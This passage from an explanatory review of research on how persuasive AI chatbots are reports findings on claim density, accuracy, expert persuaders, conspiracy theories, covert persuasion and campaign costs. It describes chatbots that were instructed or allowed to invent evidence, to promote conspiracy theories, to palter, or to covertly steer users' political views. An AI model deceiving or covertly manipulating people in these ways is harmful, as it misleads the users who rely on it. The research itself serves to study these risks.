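| A second model picks each reply (freely available models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks each reply (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
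| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The first figure is a trend across 17 models, and it is much less certain for the leading commercial ones because each company trains its models differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The trend predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are probably much larger, so post-training can matter more than size.

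According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, using a second model to pick the reply it predicts will be most persuasive raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model like this and run it on a laptop, so a company that blocks propaganda on its own chatbot does little to stop a determined propagandist. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no measurable difference.

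The researchers also gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. Telling it to "be as persuasive as you can" produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to use facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two techniques that have worked for human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. This doesn't show that the techniques are weak when humans use them, because people may respond less to sympathy from a machine.

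### Does it help to know the listener?

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were only slightly more persuasive when they had information about the person they were talking to. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's first rating and their reasons for it, and trained others on further details such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Many people fear that chatbots will be most persuasive when personalized in this way, partly because of reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted individual voters in 2016.

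The chatbots without a profile of the participant could still respond to what the participant typed, so the experiment measured what a profile adds to a conversation. It may add little because people reveal so much about themselves as they argue.

Studies of single messages, which give recipients no chance to reveal anything about themselves, disagree about whether personalisation makes a message more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive when they drew on personal data. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that advertisements were more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that such findings conflict because researchers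 personalise in different ways, some using facts such as age and others using people's existing preferences.

Targeting can also backfire if the data are wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. Appeals written for the reader's own demographic group raised more than generic ones in only one study, while appeals written for the wrong group did worse in both.

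### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the instruction to give facts worked because it raised claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. "Rents here rose by 12% last year" counts as a claim, even if it is false, but "tenants deserve better" doesn't. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the set-ups, and for 75% among commercial models.

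These are correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and a chatbot that has to give evidence may also choose more relevant arguments or organise them better. The figures for the second model, the one that picks replies, suggest that something else matters too. It made the freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those would be worth

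1.15 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 points,

which leaves about 2 points unexplained. The second model may have picked better claims, or replies that appealed to people for some other reason.

A more direct test is to stop chatbots from using facts. Waldron reports that Lin's chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers did this. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may make a chatbot's replies worse in general, so the drop in persuasiveness could have more than one cause.

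In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature at a time from a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange to others as a debate, and instructed the chatbot to inform a third group rather than persuade them. Only an instruction to persuade without evidence or factual argument substantially weakened the chatbot's effect.

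However, the same experiments cast doubt on the idea that more claims are always better. The effect held when the researchers halved the length of the replies, and also when they replaced the conversation with one tailored message. The participants had already written down why they believed the theory, so even a short reply could address their reasons. The researchers planned the first experiment to be large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they may have missed a smaller loss.

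### What extra persuasion costs in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims made by the chatbots, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o had to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Newer models weren't always more accurate. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

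The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive choices of model, training, instructions and personal information.

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Persuasive effect, those who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
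| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The last two rows imply that someone in an average conversation heard about five true claims and one false one. With the most persuasive set-up, they would hear about 16 true claims and seven false ones, so they would get more correct information but also have far more errors to find.

David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, told Science News that anyone who has to supply enough facts will eventually run out of good ones and add bad ones to fill their "fact quota". If he is right, the false claims are a by-product of pushing the chatbots to make more claims. Alternatively, falsehoods may persuade better than true claims, and the training and instructions may have worked by encouraging them.

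The evidence favours Rand's explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts. This test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the set-ups, inaccurate claims didn't make the models more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

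A chatbot may also run out of good evidence sooner on some topics than on others. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that in all three countries Lin's chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. They suggest this may be because the models' knowledge is uneven. Another possibility is that the models learned from text in which people on the right share more inaccurate claims, a pattern other researchers have found on social media.

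### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A chatbot that writes several paragraphs in a second can make more claims than any human. If making more claims is what persuades people, it should win arguments held in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or a machine. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers.

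The AI was more persuasive than every human group. The debaters could prepare in advance and practise on real participants, for prizes of up to £1,000, but their effect was still 6.0 points smaller than the AI's. The 19 canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and their effect was 5.9 points smaller. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

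The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. In another part of the experiment, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Wait for a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
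|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

Matching the length was awkward, because models only roughly follow an instruction to write a certain number of words. The researchers therefore reset the target each day:

target for remaining messages = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected).

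If the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

Coached debaters were still less persuasive than the AI, but restricting the speed and length of the AI's replies made it about as persuasive as they were. The restrictions also cut its output from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12. People rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, while their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much. Because the researchers restricted speed and length together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

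Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could detect no remaining difference between humans and AI. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. If claims account for the whole gap between the unrestricted and restricted AI, each doubling added about 2.6 points. That is a small part of the AI's total effect of about 14 points, so halving the length of a chatbot's replies might well have no noticeable effect in an experiment the size of Costello's.

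The humans' preference for stories over facts may not explain why they lost. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or sympathetic listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

The rules favoured fast writers, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or family doctor might do better. The contest took place in text, so it doesn't show how well a canvasser would do in person.

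The AI also raised more money than human canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. These are small sums, and people might be harder to persuade if they had to give up more.

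### Where the count of claims falls short

Chen and colleagues told models to give facts and evidence, using the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues, but found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

To find out why, they had another model rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. Ratings for named sources and numbers had almost no relation to how far people's views moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition or call their state representative, had the strongest link. Each extra point on that rating was associated with a shift of 0.38 on a five-point agreement scale. Rebutting what the person had said was associated with smaller shifts.

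Chen and colleagues warn that these links may not be causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition when the person is already starting to agree, and to offer a rebuttal when the person is resisting. Their rating also differs from claim density, since a chatbot can make twenty claims without naming a source.

Newer models may also make so many claims without being told to that an instruction to give facts adds little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used one of Hackenburg's persuasion prompts with a newer model and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the original experiments. This could explain why the instruction would make no difference, but not why it nearly halves GPT-5's persuasive effect. Chen and colleagues tested only two policies, so the drop may partly reflect how GPT-5 argued about those.

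Facts also seem less effective at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which chatbots tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second experiment, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing them to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

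The chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but gained signatures mostly from people who already did. Supporters may need encouragement to act more than another argument. Information can still help if it is about the action itself. In the contest over donations, for example, the researchers told Claude to explain what a gift to Save the Children would achieve.

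### How long does the effect last?

In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month after the conversation. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin's American experiment.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders, amateurs and experts together, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

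A shift of 2 points is still large for a single chat that took place most of a year earlier. But because the effect decays, a campaign would want to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, or would have to repeat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect. The decay isn't a problem for a swindler, because the victim needs to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

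### Is the writing itself persuasive?

Good prose alone can't explain these results. Champion debaters also write well, and the AI lost almost a third of its effect when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies, which probably didn't make its prose worse.

Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's lead either. In an earlier experiment, "maximisers", words such as "completely" and "absolutely", seemed to explain part of a model's advantage over humans. In the contest with experts, the AI used fewer maximisers and fewer "boosters", such as "very", than the humans did. It also hedged less, but its lead did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for all three.

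The AI's advantage seems to come from making many relevant and plausible claims very quickly. At the median conversation length of 14 minutes, 37 claims is one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. People also did not sense which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how much people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People's feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

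It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little to the effect, or that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, a long list would persuade people much as good prose does according to the argument about fluency.

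None of these experiments presented the same claims in both polished and clumsy prose, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect would remain if the same facts were presented in worse prose.

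## Does the truth have an advantage over falsehood?

Language models make it easier to argue for both true and false claims. If people respond to good arguments, a model used to argue for the truth should usually win because better evidence exists for it, and easier persuasion would then leave people better informed. The link between persuasion and factual claims seems encouraging because anyone defending the truth has real facts to draw on, although a language model can also invent facts in seconds.

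The best-known support for this hope is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds responding to that evidence, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. On a 0 to 100 scale, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. Where the researchers checked again two months later, the effect had not faded. Many psychologists had expected facts not to change believers' minds, because they thought conspiracy theories met emotional needs such as a desire for control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they didn't address each believer's own reasons.

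In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about problems with it. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening of participants described in the paper did not match its analysis code, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In a corrected dataset from September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand count 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. The main finding looks safe, because the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on deference to a machine, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment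 with 955 people, found that debunking worked even when participants thought the chatbot was human.

The truth should have less of an advantage when little evidence has come out. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Chatbots lowered people's belief in the conspiracy theories they held about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect in the 2024 paper. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on facts and logic than with older theories. It more often urged caution or asked people what evidence would change their minds.

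These experiments don't show that the truth has an advantage, because the chatbots argued only against the theories. About 1% of participants in the 2024 experiments had named a theory that was true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. GPT-4 Turbo did not measurably reduce their belief, despite being instructed to. This hints at an advantage for the truth, but there were so few of these people that the true effect could be large in either direction.

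### When the same chatbot argues both sides

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, including the person who came to believe in chemtrails and then gave up the idea. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. They also had a model with web access check the theories, and it classed 91% as false.

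Three of the experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost nothing, and another used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The third used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it promoted the theory | Fall in belief when it debunked the theory | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
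|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it raised belief in false theories about as much as it lowered it, but large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case for the theory seems to have convinced many people that it might have some truth to it, while the case against convinced a smaller number to drop it.

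People also preferred the chatbot that misled them, perhaps partly because it was agreeing with something they half believed. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot's, and found it more informative, more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI also rose more. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, leaving out conversations in which the chatbot hadn't argued as instructed, the debunking chatbot got better ratings. The preference may therefore not hold for newer models.

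The last experiment used four of those models, with their usual safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told them to promote a theory.

| Model | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

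GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so belief in the theory fell. Among the other three models, the most persuasive had the lowest proportion of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier evidence that false claims have no special power to persuade. When instructed to debunk the theory, these three models lowered belief in it by 17 to 25 points.

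### What the accuracy instruction changed

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about three-fifths and left its power to debunk them almost intact. In 14.8% of conversations, it failed to argue for the theory at all, often because it turned against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect, or 7.6 points. Together these come to

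0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the measured 4.6. On this rough reckoning, the weaker case for the theory explains slightly more of the drop than the changes of side do, though Costello and colleagues put more weight on the changes of side.

The instruction did not eliminate the effect, because a misleading case needs very few false statements. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. Someone who wanted to suggest that a mayor had a rival murdered could truthfully say that the two had quarrelled, that the police closed the case within a week and that the mayor had appointed the police chief. They would leave out that the rival died of heart disease in hospital. A fact-checker who checked each statement separately would pass them all.

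Even when allowed to invent evidence, GPT-4o mostly made accurate claims. The most accurate quarter of the conversations in which it argued for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points without safeguards and 11.5 points with them. It's therefore a little puzzling that the accuracy instruction helped as much as it did. It may have helped because it also led GPT-4o to include context that a one-sided case would leave out.

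### Why listeners don't tip the balance

An invented fact works as well as a real one on a listener who can't check either during the conversation. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of all claims predicted 89%. If listeners could reliably tell true claims from false ones, counting only the accurate ones should have improved the prediction. This also helps explain how chatbots in the researchers' British experiments could become more persuasive while becoming less accurate.

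Truth has a larger advantage when listeners already know something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, and then an adviser argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned. When a model disagreed with the participant and had no track record that could bias the comparison, it won the participant over 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false. This advantage grew with participants' confidence in their own answer, from an estimated gap of about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. It came almost entirely from participants who were confident and right, and so were hard to talk out of their answer.

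A false case can also fail when the listener can check the reasoning. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days is half its final size. The answer is day 9. When the researchers told a model to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, but few political claims are that easy to test.

In one of these experiments, other participants acted as advisers and won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth but only 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The experiment was too small to show that the truth matters less when a model is arguing, but this is plausible because most people struggle to improvise a false explanation of physics and a language model doesn't. If that is right, liars can use models to overcome this difficulty.

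### Why the truth may recover later

People may later hear someone contradict what a chatbot told them. Costello and colleagues ended every conversation in favour of a theory with a correction, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. Among people misled by the version without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. With the four newer models, the researchers also gave a correction to people who had heard the case against their theory. The effect of the debunking survived, so a true case seems to withstand scrutiny better than a false one.

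However, the conditions were ideal for correcting false beliefs. The correction came immediately, the correcting chatbot had the whole transcript, and participants had just confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Propagandists don't provide any of this to their audience. The researchers also didn't test whether a chatbot that is free to lie could undermine a true belief after an honest chatbot had spoken.

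People may also be slower to spread what a misleading chatbot tells them. In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After conversations in which the chatbot argued for the theory, support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and did not clearly change with Gemini, although all three models had greatly increased private belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Nobody posted anything in the experiment, but if real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs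 that chatbots create will spread less than true ones.

Consequences can expose a falsehood too. Someone who gets a wrong train time from a chatbot will find out at the station, but may never find out that it misinformed them about an assassination. Jones and colleagues tested how much such feedback matters. A chatbot first discussed four questions with each participant, and was either right about all four or wrong about all four. It then argued for a wrong answer to a question the participant had confidently answered correctly.

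| | Convinced by a chatbot that had been right | Convinced by a chatbot that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The 10-point gap in the bottom row is small enough to be chance, so people who got no feedback did not clearly learn to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong. People who got feedback did (top row), but feedback also made people easier to deceive when the chatbot had been right until then. A source that is honest about small things can therefore use the trust it has earned to pass off one important lie.

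### What depends on permission to lie

The largest increases in conspiracy belief came from models whose instructions let them invent evidence. These results show what someone could do on purpose, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary chatbot will promote a conspiracy theory to a user who asks whether it is true. However, whoever builds a chatbot on top of a model writes its instructions, so the user may not know what they are.

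GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations both with and without its safeguards, so the standard safeguards had not been stopping it. GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist. Removing its safeguards would probably matter much more, although Costello and colleagues did not test this. The accuracy instruction offers no protection against someone who controls the instructions, because they can leave it out.

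Ordinary chatbots can still spread falsehoods by mistake. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several of them about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published articles on those claims. A public correction may therefore not reach someone who asks a chatbot.

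## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

A chatbot can change people's minds only if they talk to it. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a topic the researchers had chosen. A real campaign has to find people, get them to reply and keep them interested, so its influence is a product of three things:

total influence = people reached × share who engage × average effect on each person who engages.

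Most experiments measure only whether people are persuaded once they are paying attention. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found that AI out-persuades canvassers, but their participants had already agreed to talk.

A court election in Wisconsin in April 2026 gives an idea of the other two. A group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided and invited them to question a "virtual assistant" that favoured the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, which is about 0.9%. Suppose that talking to the chatbot won over 5% of those who replied. Then

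1,100,000 × 0.009 × 0.05 ≈ 500 votes.

If everyone had replied, the same effect would have produced 55,000 votes. Even 500 votes may be too high, because someone who sends one text hasn't had the sort of conversation that experiments measure. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that only 10–20% of people who respond to such chatbots exchange ten or more texts. If the chatbot affected only them, the total would be 50 to 100 votes. Taylor won easily, so the chatbot almost certainly didn't decide the race.

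### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't have to look for people to talk to, because they come to it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could achieve by secretly telling its chatbot to influence users. They built their own chatbot, with web search and other features of commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

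- 1,422 people used a version that covertly argued against their own view of universal basic income, the proposal that the government should regularly pay everyone a sum of money with no conditions.
- 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert instruction was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when discussing jobs or taxes. The researchers chose this issue because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions.

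Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest and suggested questions about money, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
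|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gain in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

For the last row, the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal, so the points are percentages of people, not points on the 0 to 100 opinion scale used in most of the earlier experiments. The 1-point gain is not distinguishable from zero, because the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

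One might think that the covert argument failed simply because so few people met it. To check, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who did. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, so

effect on those who heard the argument ≈ 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. So most of the gap arises because the covert argument was weak, rather than because it was rare. When the chatbot brought up basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repeating such brief remarks didn't seem to help. Participants whose usual topics offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

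Timing also explains some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old when they measured their effect. If the open conversation's effect had faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, only twice the estimated effect on people who heard the covert argument.

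The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate experiment, the two that powered the chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued openly. During the first four weeks, the researchers had also given the chatbot a hidden instruction to present social media favourably, and had paid participants to discuss the subject. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction can therefore work reasonably well if users are already discussing the subject.

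The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the covert group didn't use the chatbot measurably less during the experiment.

The design probably exaggerated the effect in some ways and understated it in others. The researchers tested one issue on which people should be easy to persuade, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which created more chances for persuasion than ordinary use would. But a company less worried about being noticed could have its model argue harder, or use post-training to make it more persuasive. Participants also knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information, and most never tried the more persuasive of the two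 models. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey because the initial effect was so small, so we don't know how long it lasted.

### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

Campaigns that don't own a popular chatbot have to pay to find people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated how much this costs compared with ordinary advertising. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that remained a month later. They then bought real advertisements on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and calculated

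cost per persuaded voter = cost per person ÷ lasting effect on each person.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Meta advertisement for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot conversation through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

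Chatbots look cheaper, but this depends on the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would be just as persuasive in real life as in the experiment, and that videos would keep only 1% of their effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect a video would keep, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%. With that figure, a video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and a persuaded voter would cost

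$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7,

which is far less than with any of the chatbots. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

A conversation through the first Meta advertisement cost $3.68. Only about 5 cents of that paid for running the model, and nearly all the rest went on finding someone willing to talk. This counts against the premise that the cost of writing is what limits persuasion, at least for political campaigns. Language models do save money, since a human canvasser would cost much more than 5 cents per conversation, but campaigns still have to pay to get people's attention.

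Getting attention on a large scale is also hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes under their cautious assumption, or nearly 300,000 under the experts' median estimate.

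### How do people judge campaigns that use AI?

Voters may also resent a campaign that texts them with a chatbot. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", used chatbots to text voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that he called using them probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

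Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Each then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact people about it, using either a human or a chatbot, either to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the idea on seven-point scales.

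| Effect of using a chatbot instead of a human | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable the contact is | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| How much good it would do | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| How much it threatens their freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation responsible | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | no clear effect | no clear effect |

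People also judged the campaign more harshly when it openly aimed to persuade, and this aim raised their sense of threat much more than the chatbot did (by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain). Using a chatbot to persuade was no worse than the two effects added together, although the researchers had expected it to be. In Britain, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on several measures.

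Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that people who disliked the idea of a campaign chatbot were no less willing to talk to one. In Britain, those who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot than other people were, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine isn't awkward. A chatbot might therefore reach some people who would never open the door to a canvasser. But participants only imagined being contacted, and saying one would reply to a campaign is easier than actually replying.

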